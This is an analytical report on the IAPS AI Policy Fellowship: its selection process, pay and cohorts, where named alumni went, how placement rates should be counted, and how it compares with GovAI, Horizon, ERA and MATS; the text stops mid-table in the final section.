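# Where IAPS AI Policy Fellows Go, and the Fellowship's Place in the AI Governance Talent Pipeline

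## The fellowship and what counts as a placement

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank that studies how governments and companies should respond to advanced artificial intelligence. It has offices in Washington, D.C. and London. Since 2024 it has run the IAPS AI Policy Fellowship, a paid three-month programme for people who want to work in AI policy.

IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* lists three areas of research. Frontier security concerns threats to defence and public safety, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Compute policy concerns the chips and data centres that large models need, and how the United States can enforce its export controls. International strategy is largely about competition between the United States and China and the new government bodies that test AI models.

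Training was part of IAPS's plan from the beginning. Rethink Priorities, the California think tank that set IAPS up, announced the launch in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which tasks IAPS with producing research that ends in concrete recommendations and with strengthening coordination and talent pipelines in AI governance. Rethink Priorities is still the fiscal sponsor. According to IAPS's governance page, this means that Rethink Priorities handles IAPS's operations and that IAPS answers to Rethink Priorities' board.

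A May 2023 online discussion, held when Rethink Priorities still had an in-house AI governance team, helps explain why a think tank would take on training. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *AI strategy career pipeline*, complained that the route into AI governance work had become unusually weak, with few job openings and several summer programmes not running that year. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, now IAPS's chief strategy officer, replied that his organisation had lacked the capacity and money for a fellowship that year but might run one the next. He was more excited about creating permanent jobs, though, because he thought the bigger bottleneck was "what people do after they do a fellowship".

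IAPS could not remove that bottleneck by hiring its own graduates. In its review of 2025, IAPS (2025) reported 29 fellows and ten new staff. Even if all ten had been fellows, which is unlikely, most of the cohort would still have needed work elsewhere.

Philanthropy funds both halves of the work, since IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a grant of $2,916,898 for salaries and other operating costs, "including researcher development". *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support (April 2024)* (2024) records another $828,049 on the same terms. Both were general grants, so they don't show what the fellowship itself costs.

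### From application to final presentation

The next cohort runs from February 22 to May 14, 2027. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* describes the selection process. Candidates first send an application, and IAPS replies by mid-October. Those who pass complete a written task and a short pre-recorded interview, then a live interview in November. IAPS aims to choose the cohort by early December. It mainly looks for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding what AI will lead to. Policy or government experience, research skills and writing skills help but are not required, and IAPS expects no technical expertise.

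More than 5,600 people applied for the 29 places in the 2025 cohort, or about 190 for each place. The applicant figure, which an aggregator also cites, comes from IAPS's own review of that year. Fellows chosen from so many applicants would probably have done well in the job market without any fellowship, which complicates every later claim about what the programme achieved.

After selecting fellows, IAPS asks which projects and mentors they prefer and looks for a fit among its researchers and outside contacts. The mentor has the final say. Most fellows join work their supervisor already has under way, but a few who have a strong idea of their own and the skills to carry it out pursue it independently under supervision. This is a little looser than in the first call for applicants, which On Think Tanks posted, where fellows were to work on their supervisor's agenda.

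Fellows choose between two tracks, or ask IAPS to decide. On the Research track, a fellow agrees on a research question with their supervisor in the first weeks, then leads the analysis and writing, aiming to produce publishable work. Fellows on the Applied track do hands-on policy work, and have run workshops, helped to assess grant applications and worked on policy memos. IAPS recommends this track to people from government, operations or grantmaking who already have professional skills but lack AI policy experience. The choice of track affects how to judge the results, because a Research fellow leaves with a report that a future employer can read, while much of an Applied fellow's work may never appear under their name.

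Some supervisors work for partner organisations. Of the four mentors IAPS features from its 2026 cohort, two are IAPS staff. The others are Mauricio Baker, who works on AI verification at the research institute RAND and at Oxford, and Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. One 2026 Senior Fellow, a former senior US Army official, worked with The Future Society on implementing state AI safety laws. An arrangement like this gives the partner three months to see how someone works before deciding whether to hire them.

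The main programme opens with two weeks in Washington. Every fellow must attend, and IAPS supports travel and accommodation. Fellows meet their supervisors, train on AI systems and policy problems, test their project plans on one another, and go to roundtables and briefings. They then spend ten weeks on their projects, in Washington, in London or remotely. The Washington office hosts more events, but IAPS cannot sponsor visas, so only people who already have the right to work in the United States can choose it.

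During those ten weeks, each fellow meets weekly with their mentor and has a weekly coaching session with an IAPS coordinator on both the project and career plans. Fellows also attend work-in-progress sessions with IAPS staff and give a presentation in the final week. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *AI Policy Fellowship*, a copy of the 2026 call, mentions projects including briefings for government officials, opinion articles, a 200-person international conference and help with the operations of a newly created AI policy organisation.

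The fellowship lasts twelve weeks by default, but fellows can apply for an extension during the programme. IAPS reports that more than half of its last cohort extended by four to twelve weeks. Anyone counting jobs on the official closing date would therefore find much of the cohort still on the programme, not yet in a new job or back in their old one.

### Cohorts and pay

IAPS planned to take ten fellows in its first round in 2024 but took twelve, and later profiled all of them. The 2025 cohort had 29 fellows. The 2026 cohort had 28, by a count of the profiles in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. For spring 2027, IAPS expects to select up to 45, depending on the quality of the applicants.

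IAPS appoints people as Fellows or, if they have more experience, as Senior Fellows. The cohort was about the same size in 2025 and 2026, but the share of Senior Fellows rose from about a sixth (five of 29) to more than a third (ten of 28). The 2026 figure can be counted from IAPS's own profiles. The 2025 figure of five is less certain because it comes from an automated check of IAPS's roster published by Longterm Wiki (2026), though the same check gave the total of 29 that IAPS confirms.

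Fellows in the summer 2026 round received $15,000 and Senior Fellows $22,000, according to the notice Rutgers posted for its students. For 2027 the stipends are $18,000 and $24,000, plus $3,000 for anyone based in Washington or London. The new basic rates are equivalent to $72,000 and $96,000 a year. Fellows also get healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development, and IAPS gives some of them extra money to support a career move after the programme. At this level of pay, a mid-career professional can consider taking three months out, which may be one reason the senior grade has grown.

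### Five things that can happen next

According to the 2024 call, the fellowship was meant to build the skills and connections for a longer-term career in AI governance, so it is fair to ask what jobs fellows got. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a job. The table separates five outcomes that a phrase like "went on to" can conflate. The examples come from IAPS's profiles of its first cohort, except in the last row, which draws on its 2027 call.

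| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | A new post that a fellow takes up after the programme | A technical project manager became a senior programme manager in responsible AI at Microsoft |
| Host hire | A placement at the organisation that supervised the fellow's project | A fellow who led a public consultation under a Future Society supervisor joined its Paris staff |
| Return to an earlier job | The fellow goes back to, or never left, a post held before the programme | A consultant at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs continued there |
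| Further fellowship | Another fixed-term programme of training or research | A former US government analyst planned to continue through RAND's TASP fellowship in technology and security policy |
| Further study | A degree that the fellow begins or resumes | A 2024 fellow went on to a doctorate in computer science at Oxford |

A host hire is a real job and counts as a placement, but it should be counted separately because the host has already worked with the fellow for three months and may have taken them on partly to fill a post. A hire by an employer with no part in the programme is better evidence that employers in general value the fellowship. If IAPS staff supervised a fellow's project and IAPS then hires the fellow, that is also a host hire.

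Fellows' careers do not always fit a single category. One 2024 fellow stayed on as a contractor at the US cybersecurity agency CISA and also took a part-time advisory role at IAPS. By main occupation, this is a return to an earlier job, though a generous count could include it as a placement. Another planned to look for a role in UK AI policy, which should not count as a placement until the fellow has a post.

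The date of a source can also change how a fellow is classed. In its account of the first cohort, IAPS wrote that Sumaya Nur Adan would continue as an affiliate of an Oxford research initiative and keep working with IAPS on a project. By the time of the 2027 call, she had co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and gone on to the doctorate in the table. Both descriptions were right when IAPS published them, but she would count differently towards a placement rate (the share of a cohort with a placement) depending on which one was used.

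Vague outcome claims are common among programmes of this kind. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them, not including IAPS. She singled out a claim by BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety and governance, that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". BlueDot did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage covered. IAPS publishes no placement rate in its 2027 call. It names employers that have hired its alumni full-time, including RAND and the Institute for Progress, but the list doesn't show how many alumni were hired.

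### The pipeline, and who is in it

People in the field use "talent pipeline" to mean the sequence of courses, fellowships and first jobs through which newcomers enter. A commenter on the essay *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* described the usual start as taking an introductory course, such as BlueDot's, and then applying to the competitive paid fellowships. Newcomers learn the vocabulary and the main arguments in the course. During the fellowship they gain a finished piece of work, a supervisor who can vouch for it and a set of contacts, all of which they use when applying for a first job. In an advertisement for a *Talent Program Manager*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that runs its own fellowship, calls the way the field finds, develops and places people "a pressing challenge".

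Many people take a less direct route. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at IAPS, did two technical training programmes as well as the GovAI summer fellowship and the IAPS fellowship before he joined the staff. But most fellows seem to do only one fellowship. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay went through more than 600 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight into a job. About 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did one afterwards. Only twelve of the profiles were from IAPS; four of those fellows had done an earlier fellowship and none did a later one. Clay estimates that he found between a third and a half of all alumni, and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, so the true shares may be higher.

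IAPS's 2026 cohort is too varied to fit a single picture of the talent pipeline well. It ranges from a second-year undergraduate in mathematics and political science to officials and officers with at least twenty years of experience. According to their biographies, ten of the 18 Fellows were studying for a degree when IAPS published the list, and at least seven of the ten Senior Fellows had jobs, including a Marine Corps pilot, a professor of public administration and an official at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

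It would be normal for those 17 people, well over half the cohort, to return to their course or job in the month after the fellowship, though some no doubt applied because they wanted to leave. A placement rate measured then would count the undergraduate who returns to university as a failure, and also the official who returns to the UK institute better equipped for the work there.

The undergraduate's result will not be visible for years. A fair measure would be whether they work on AI policy two or three years after graduating, with a master's degree or a second fellowship along the way counted as progress. For the official, a change of employer may be irrelevant, or even a loss if it takes someone who understands AI out of government. A better measure would be whether their duties changed and whether anything from the project informed a decision. That is harder to find out, since professional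 profiles don't record it and the official may not be free to say. A placement rate works best for the people in between, such as an engineer or a lawyer who has left one career and needs a first job in another.

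## Where the fellows went

The 2024 cohort is the only one for which IAPS has published next steps for every fellow. IAPS wrote that account within a year of the programme's end in October 2024, so it mostly covers first jobs and plans, and several fellows have moved on since. The evidence for later cohorts covers individual fellows and comes largely from employers' staff pages.

### Three placement rates for 2024

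Five of the twelve fellows had started or accepted a staff job when IAPS wrote about them. Amin Oueslati, Jonathan Schmidt and Tereza Zoumpalova had joined The Future Society, where they had done their projects. Vinay Hiremath had accepted a position at GovAI in London. Rida Fayyaz, who had managed technical projects at companies including Tesla and Apple, was working on responsible AI at Microsoft.

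Two more had plans or affiliations that might count as placements under a looser definition. Romeo Dean was due to join the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop, after finishing his master's degree at Harvard. Tao Burga had become a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy, and was going to work at New York University. Calling a non-resident fellowship a placement would be generous, since it is usually an affiliation rather than a salaried job.

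Another four were continuing with work or study. Christopher Covino stayed with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Ulysse Richard stayed with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs while finishing a master's thesis. Sumaya Nur Adan planned to continue as an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Christian Chung planned to combine a fellowship at RAND with his doctorate at Princeton.

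| What counts as a placement | Fellows this adds | Running total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff post started or accepted | Fayyaz, Hiremath, Oueslati, Schmidt, Zoumpalova | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Also a planned job or a non-resident fellowship | Burga, Dean | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Also continuing work, study or a further fellowship | Chung, Covino, Nur Adan, Richard | 11 of 12 | 92% |

Only Jamie Bernardi falls outside all three definitions, because he was still planning to look for a role in UK AI policy. He was not a weak candidate, having co-founded BlueDot Impact and been a fellow at GovAI before IAPS.

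The lowest rate is the most informative, because fellows who returned to the UN or continued a doctorate would probably have done so without the fellowship. But it includes three host hires. Excluding those, two of the twelve fellows (17%) had a new staff post. With only twelve fellows, one person changes these rates by about eight percentage points.

The rates have risen over time. Dean, Burga and Covino have since taken staff posts, bringing the total to eight of twelve (67%), or nine (75%) if co-founding an organisation, as Nur Adan has done, counts as a placement. These later figures include anyone who has held such a post since the fellowship, even if they have left it, and would rise again if Bernardi, Chung or Richard took one. They are harder to attribute to IAPS because some of these people did other work between the fellowship and the post.

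### Think tanks and non-profits

The Future Society hired three fellows from the 2024 cohort, a quarter of the total, and all three continued the work they had been doing as fellows. Oueslati, a former McKinsey consultant, had led the organisation's contribution to two working groups on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU AI Act. He then took a job in Berlin representing the organisation in the same two groups. Schmidt had analysed drafts of the code, especially what developers must monitor once a model is on the market, and became an analyst in Brussels working partly on the code. Zoumpalova had led a civil society consultation before the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, and took a job there on projects related to the summit.

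It seems that The Future Society needed help drafting a code and preparing for a summit, and hired three fellows who already knew the work. It might have hired for those tasks anyway, in which case the fellowship affected who got the jobs more than whether the jobs existed. That still helps the fellows and their employer, but it adds fewer people to the field than three placements would suggest.

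The jobs outlasted the events that led to them. By June 2026, Amin Oueslati had risen from Associate to Senior Associate at The Future Society and also held a research affiliation at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Amin Oueslati*. In August 2026, The Future Society's profile, *Tereza Zoumpalova*, still listed her as an Associate, with a focus on international AI governance and the summit among her past work.

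In August 2025, GovAI's *Vinay Hiremath* listed Hiremath as a Research Scholar working on technical problems in AI governance and on international agreements. For his IAPS project, he had designed a framework for auditing how people use AI while protecting their privacy. IAPS does not mention GovAI as a host for that project, so he does not seem to have been hired by his host. He had relevant experience before IAPS, including helping to teach technical AI safety courses, which GovAI may have valued as much as the fellowship.

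Dean did take the job he had planned, and AI Futures Project lists him as a researcher. He is also now a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He forecasts computing power and security, work close to his fellowship project with Chung, which studied how far world powers could monitor one another's AI development.

Burga took longer to settle. During the fellowship he co-wrote a paper with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, on what American chip firms might gain from building governance mechanisms into their chips. After the fellowship he worked at New York University as a junior research scientist and kept his non-resident post at IFP, according to CNAS's *Tao Burga*. He has since become a Technology Fellow at IFP. IFP's *Tao Burga* lists seven publications between March 2025 and January 2026, several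 of them on whether the United States should sell particular Nvidia chips to China.

Burga's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a fellowship from the qualities of the person who won it. The compute policy he worked on at IAPS is clearly related to his current work. But *Tao Burga*, IAPS's profile from when he arrived, records that he had already co-led an AI safety group at Brown University, helped to teach an AI policy course and written a thesis on AI in nuclear command systems. He would probably have ended up in AI policy anyway, but the fellowship may have given him his specialism and perhaps got him there sooner.

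### IAPS's own staff

At least two former fellows have become researchers at IAPS. One of them, Christopher Covino, held other roles first. During the fellowship, he was also an adviser at a consultancy, The Rosslyn Group, and a visiting analyst at The Future Society, according to his author note at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The Cipher Brief's *Christopher Covino* lists him at The Rosslyn Group, where clients included CISA, and as Senior Policy Advisor at IAPS. IAPS's *Christopher Covino* lists him as a Senior Researcher and CISA as an earlier employer.

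He now counts as a think tank hire, and he gave up a role advising a government agency in order to do research. He may not be a host hire in the strict sense, because IAPS does not name his supervisor and the visiting post suggests he might have worked with The Future Society. But IAPS had known him as a fellow and then as an adviser before he joined the research staff, so it had more than his CV to judge him by.

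Dave Banerjee moved faster. He must have been a 2025 fellow, because IAPS's lists for 2024 and 2026 do not include him. The 2025 programme ran from September to November. He wrote a report on AI integrity, which means making sure nobody has tampered with an AI system or given it hidden loyalties. By February 2026 he was a Research Associate on the compute policy team, according to IAPS's *Dave Banerjee*, and by November IAPS listed him as a Researcher. He had also completed three other programmes, any of which could have contributed to his hiring. He also works as a research manager at ERA Cambridge, another fellowship programme.

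IAPS is unlikely to hire many more fellows soon. It had no open positions in November 2026, three months before the next cohort was due to start.

### Government and international bodies

IAPS says some alumni have found full-time work in government, but there is no clear case of a named fellow taking a new government post after the programme. Richard already worked at the UN disarmament office before the programme and continued there. His project suited that job well, since it was about measures states could realistically agree to that would make AI development more predictable.

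Nur Adan is a possible exception. In its account of the 2024 cohort, IAPS introduced her as a Senior AI Risk adviser at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It did not say when she started or list the post among her next steps. If she started after the fellowship, she was the only fellow with a new government job, and the lowest placement rate for 2024 should be six of twelve instead of five.

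The 2026 cohort has much more government experience, but most of the public information about it predates the fellowship. IAPS published the fellows' biographies around the start of the programme in June. At that point, Ben Carroll worked on national security at the UK AI Security Institute, and Jack He was a policy officer in the Australian department that set up that country's AI safety institute. Fabio Garcia was a US Marine Corps pilot working on autonomous aircraft, and Nico Marquardt was a local parliamentary leader in Potsdam, Germany. Anyone who searches for IAPS alumni in government next year will probably find these four first, but unless they have changed jobs, they will have returned to positions they held before the fellowship.

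For at least five others in the cohort, a government job would be a new post. Yvette Bourcicot had been a senior official in the US Department of the Army, Kevin Cutright was a retired Army officer, and Kristina Kempkey and Michelle Parker had worked for the US aid agency USAID. Tom Steer had left the UK government after six years and was studying at Yale. Calvin Duff is harder to classify, because his biography covers a decade in the British Foreign Office and then a fellowship at GovAI without making clear whether he had resigned or was on leave. Classifying cases like his requires a start date for each job, which short biographies rarely include.

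The same problem comes up outside government. Parker was already director of AI at NetHope, which supports humanitarian organisations. Robert Greer was already a professor at Texas A&M University, and Nicoleta Kyosovska already worked on EU and international AI policy at a Brussels think tank. All three could appear on a list of alumni in impressive AI jobs even if the fellowship didn't change where they work.

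IAPS has not yet reported a new job for anyone in this cohort. Its call for 2027 features two of the fellows, Bourcicot and Severin Field, but describes only their projects and earlier careers. This is not a bad sign, because the programme ran from June to August and some fellows may have finished only in November, after an extension of up to twelve weeks.

### AI companies

There is no confirmed case of an IAPS fellow working at a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI models. The nearest is Fayyaz at Microsoft, which builds its own AI models and sells access to those of other companies. The job there was a good match for Fayyaz's fellowship project, a classification of safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). It was also in technical programme management, which Fayyaz had already done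 for years, so the fellowship may have helped an experienced manager move into responsible AI without changing profession.

Other fellows had worked in technology before the fellowship, so those jobs are not outcomes of it. Field had been an engineer at Intel, and Bourcicot had held roles at Facebook and Airbnb. Gabriel Hauss was working at a start-up that sells AI agents to industrial sales teams.

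IAPS says alumni have gone into industry but names no company. It would have some reason to advertise a hire by a well-known lab, so the omission is evidence that there hasn't been one. The evidence is slight because the later jobs of nearly all the 2025 fellows are unknown.

### Further study and further fellowships

Nur Adan's doctorate and the AI security centre she co-founded did not replace her 2024 plan, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed her as a research affiliate in April 2026. A count with one outcome per person could put her under study, non-profits or continuing work. She is probably best described as having stayed in the field and taken on more responsibility.

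Chung's case is less clear. He had spent over a decade as a US government foreign affairs analyst and was already a doctoral student when he came to IAPS. His second fellowship, at RAND, could be a step towards a research career, or a way to fund and develop his doctoral work before returning to government. There is no sign that he took it because he had not found a job.

At least five of the 28 people in the 2026 cohort had also held a fellowship in AI safety, governance or law before joining IAPS. Field and Kempkey came from MATS, Duff from GovAI, Jonathan Iwry from the Institute for Law and AI, and Maximus Rafla from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. When one of them gets a job, at least two programmes can list that person as a success. If each does, adding up their alumni would overstate how many people the field has gained.

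### Checking IAPS's list of employers

IAPS's 2027 call lists seven employers, without fellows' names or dates. The table compares this list with the fellows whose later positions are public.

| Organisation | Named fellows | How well they fit the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Oueslati, Schmidt, Zoumpalova | Staff posts, all of them host hires |
| IAPS | Banerjee, Covino | Research posts at the organisation that runs the fellowship |
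| AI Futures Project | Dean | A research post after he finished his degree |
| Institute for Progress | Burga | His current post, after an affiliation there and a university job |
| RAND | Chung | A planned fellowship, which may not be what IAPS means |
| Center for Health Security | No named match | Unknown |
| Future of Life Institute | No named match | Unknown |

Four of the seven have a good match, so the list seems accurate as far as anyone can check. It is also incomplete, and the omissions don't always favour IAPS. GovAI is missing, even though it hired Hiremath and is one of the best-known organisations in the field. The list is better read as a set of examples than as a complete record of where fellows went.

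The list has grown, but the growth is weak evidence of recent hiring. In the 2026 call that Effective Altruism New Zealand copied, IAPS named only RAND, the Institute for Progress, the Center for Health Security and itself. It has since added three organisations. Two of them, The Future Society and the AI Futures Project, match people from the 2024 cohort, and The Future Society had made its three hires before the 2026 call went out. Only the third, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, might reflect a new hire, but there is no name or date to confirm it.

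IAPS also says its fellows have founded organisations, obtained academic posts and appeared on lists of the best AI policy researchers. Nur Adan's centre and Burga's time at New York University support the first two claims. IAPS does not name the fellows or the lists for the third.

The largest gap in the placement data is the 2025 cohort. Its fellows have had a year to find work, so a count now would be more informative than the 2024 count was. IAPS has published a roster, but Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) found nothing in it on placements. Banerjee is the only one of the 29 fellows whose later job this report can give with confidence. The cohort's placement rate could therefore be anything from 3%, if he was the only one placed, to 100%. The unmatched hires at the Center for Health Security and the Future of Life Institute may well come from this cohort, but they could also be 2024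 fellows who moved later.

IAPS's older profiles are of little use for finding out what fellows did next. Burga's still describes his work at IAPS in the future tense, and *Sumaya Nur Adan*, an IAPS profile, covers her earlier research but omits her doctorate and the centre she co-founded. Employers' pages are more current but cover only people with employers, so a fellow who spent a year looking for AI policy work and then returned to an unrelated career would barely appear in them. Relying on these pages therefore tends to make a programme look more successful than it was.

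There is also a bias in the other direction, because government departments seldom publish profiles of junior staff and people in national security may have good reasons not to advertise their jobs. With so many officials and officers among its recent fellows, IAPS could have alumni in government posts that no outside search would find. IAPS could find them much more easily by asking its alumni.

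## Comparison with GovAI, Horizon, ERA Cambridge and MATS

Several organisations besides IAPS prepare people for work on AI policy or AI safety, and some have published more than IAPS has about what their alumni do next. GovAI, ERA Cambridge and MATS work much as IAPS does. Each participant does a research project with a mentor, and the job search mostly comes afterwards. The Horizon Fellowship instead pays people to work in a US government office or a Washington think tank for up to two years.

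### What each programme offers

GovAI's fellowship is the closest to IAPS's. GovAI presents it as a way to launch or accelerate a career in AI governance and policy. It lasts three months. London has winter and summer cohorts, and Washington has had cohorts since October 2025. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* lists a stipend of £12,000 plus help with travel for the latest London summer cohort, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* lists $21,000 for Washington. GovAI sponsors short work visas for London but not for Washington.

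GovAI's research fellows choose their topics more freely than IAPS fellows, who usually join work their supervisor has already begun. The GovAI fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* sets no degree requirement, but GovAI expects the strongest candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience in policy.

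In summer 2026, GovAI added an Applied track for people who want to work in areas such as operations, communications or programme management. GovAI and partner organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, propose the projects. Example projects in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* include organising a series of events and designing a training programme for policymakers. IAPS also has an Applied track, so the two fellowships are now more alike than when GovAI offered only research.

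They are also about equally hard to get into. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 18,000 applications and 81 fellows for 2025, although its director's introduction gives 74 fellows. If all the applications were for the fellowship, GovAI received between 220 and 245 for each place, compared with about 190 at IAPS.

ERA runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, England. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports that the organisation has supported more than 200 fellows and aims to give each of them a concrete research problem to take charge of. Former fellows mention being supervised by both a mentor and a research manager. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* profiles 26 people, and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* profiles another 24. Of those 50, 16 worked on technical AI safety, 18 on technical governance (for example, how to verify what a data centre is doing) and 16 on law and policy.

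ERA's fellows are as varied as IAPS's. They range from undergraduates to a former adviser to Malaysia's economy minister. One winter fellow already worked at Anthropic and another at the UK AI Security Institute.

MATS is larger and mainly technical. It organises its research into streams, each with its own mentors and agenda. Most of the streams listed for winter 2026 are technical, and the most common label is "Empirical", which generally means experiments on AI models. There are also two streams for people interested in AI policy, both labelled "Policy and Governance". One is in Washington, and the other is in the San Francisco Bay Area and also covers strategy and forecasting.

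About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and around 120 received offers, or one for every 18 applicants, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions and alumni data. The analysis is not on the programme's own website, but its level of detail suggests that the author had access to internal records. Applicants who pass the early stages choose particular streams, and the streams rank them. MATS fellows have therefore persuaded a specific mentor to take them by the time they are admitted, whereas IAPS matches fellows with mentors after selection.

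Horizon recruits experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies who want to enter public service. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's call for 2027, lists three grades. Junior fellows usually have less than three years' full-time experience, fellows have at least three years or a PhD, and senior fellows, a new grade, have about twelve years or more. No grade requires a policy background.

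| Programme | Length | Location | Pay | Typical entrant | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Three months | London or Washington | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | Graduates, researchers and policy professionals | A supervisor from GovAI's staff or network |
| Horizon | Six months for junior fellows, 12 for others, with possible renewal | Washington | Base salary of $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, by grade | Technology experts, often new to policy | The host office |
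| ERA | | Cambridge, England | | Students, researchers, lawyers and officials | A mentor and a research manager |
| MATS | | San Francisco Bay Area, London or Washington | | Mostly technical researchers | The stream's mentor |

ERA's lists of fellows and MATS's list of streams do not include length or pay, so those cells are blank.

### Horizon's different route into a job

Horizon's selected candidates take part-time remote training from January to March while keeping their existing job or course. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy. In April and May they approach possible hosts. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, but the host decides whom to take. The fellow then works full time under the host's direction, on a salary paid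 by Horizon.

Horizon calls this a "placement", but the fellow is still on the programme and is not on the host's payroll. "Posting" is a better word here because "placement" has a different meaning when used for IAPS alumni.

A posting addresses an employer's main worry about hiring someone from outside policy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that when he previously recruited for a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it felt risky to hire people who knew the technology but had no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Because Horizon pays, an office can try out an engineer for a year at little cost.

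IAPS, GovAI and ERA reduce the same risk less directly. A new employer still has to judge whether someone who wrote a good report would be useful in a busy congressional office. Projects with partner organisations narrow the difference, but three months is a short trial, and the partner may have no vacancy afterwards.

Horizon took its model from the Technology Policy Fellowship at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that has also funded IAPS. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a programme with the same three stages of training, matching and a funded post of six or twelve months. It put $2,869,940 into the first cohort, in 2022, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including training and other running costs. According to biographies that Open Philanthropy published, ten fellows went to think tanks and five into government, three of them at federal agencies and two in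 Congress.

Zwetsloot ran the fellowship from the start, but he had no non-profit of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated it. After one cycle it moved to Horizon, a new, separate organisation. Open Philanthropy gave launch grants, and Horizon began raising money from other donors. The design has changed little since then, though pay has gone up. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and the equivalent grade will receive $130,000 in 2027.

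The 2022 rules also show why a matching rate is weak evidence about careers. Candidates had two months after training to find a host, or three weeks if they were going to Congress. Anyone who failed left the programme, and only those who succeeded officially became fellows, so 100% of fellows had a host by definition. Horizon now calls participants fellows from the training stage, so its current rate of nearly 100% is more informative. But it still measures the share of people who reached the funded part of the programme, and the same measure at IAPS would be close to 100%.

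### Who does more than one fellowship

Some people do several of these programmes before they find a permanent job. The main evidence on how common this is comes from Christopher Clay's study of LinkedIn profiles, which covers nine fellowships, including GovAI, ERA, MATS and IAPS but not Horizon. Of the 647 people in the study, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
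|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA seems to come early in the sequence of fellowships, since twice as many of its alumni did another fellowship after it as before it. MATS shows the opposite pattern, and GovAI falls in between. Claire Dennis, whom ERA features among its alumni, followed this order. She did ERA in 2023, was later a Research Scholar at GovAI (a one-year visiting post), and now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

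Recent cohorts include plenty of exceptions to this order. One of ERA's summer 2026 fellows had already done MATS, and two had done the Talos fellowship in EU AI policy. Jackson Lopez was an IAPS fellow in 2025 and joined ERA's next winter cohort. People probably take whichever good offer comes first, and some use a second fellowship to change subject.

Clay's figures suggest that IAPS is a programme people do last, but they cover only 12 people. If IAPS alumni were as likely as the average person in the study to do another fellowship afterwards, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that none of the 12 had done one. IAPS also ran its first cohort only in 2024, so its alumni had less time to start something else. Lopez is one clear case of a later fellowship, and Christian Chung's planned move to RAND would be another.

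The study's count of links between programmes also has a problem. Clay reports nine direct links between GovAI and IAPS, meaning that someone went straight from one to the other. That is hard to reconcile with only four of his IAPS alumni having done any other fellowship.

The discrepancy extends beyond IAPS. Someone who did two of the nine fellowships should appear under both, so the separate totals should add up to more than 647. They exceed it by only 18, but Clay's list of the strongest links includes 43 between pairs of the nine programmes, which should have produced at least 43 extra entries. He may have listed some people under a single programme but used their whole career history to count links. In that case, several GovAI alumni in his data also did IAPS but are missing from the IAPS row, and the finding that nobody did a later fellowship could be wrong. Alternatively, he may have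 counted many links twice, once from each programme's list. That would reduce the 43 to about 22, close to the 18 extra entries, but it cannot fully explain an odd count like nine.

We can't tell which is right without the underlying data. Jamie Bernardi, Dave Banerjee and Calvin Duff are alumni of both GovAI and IAPS, but it's uncertain how many others there are.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of people did another fellowship afterwards. But a second fellowship can be a reasonable step for someone who needs six months to change career instead of three, and one person who replied to him compared it to a student doing several internships. It would be more worrying if people kept doing fellowships because they could not find jobs. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because LinkedIn profiles do not record how many jobs someone applied for.

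### Why the outcome figures cannot rank the programmes

Horizon's figure is the highest that a programme has published for itself, and GovAI's is the most clearly defined. The table lists both alongside Clay's estimate, the MATS survey and the strictest count for IAPS's 2024 cohort.

| Group | Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
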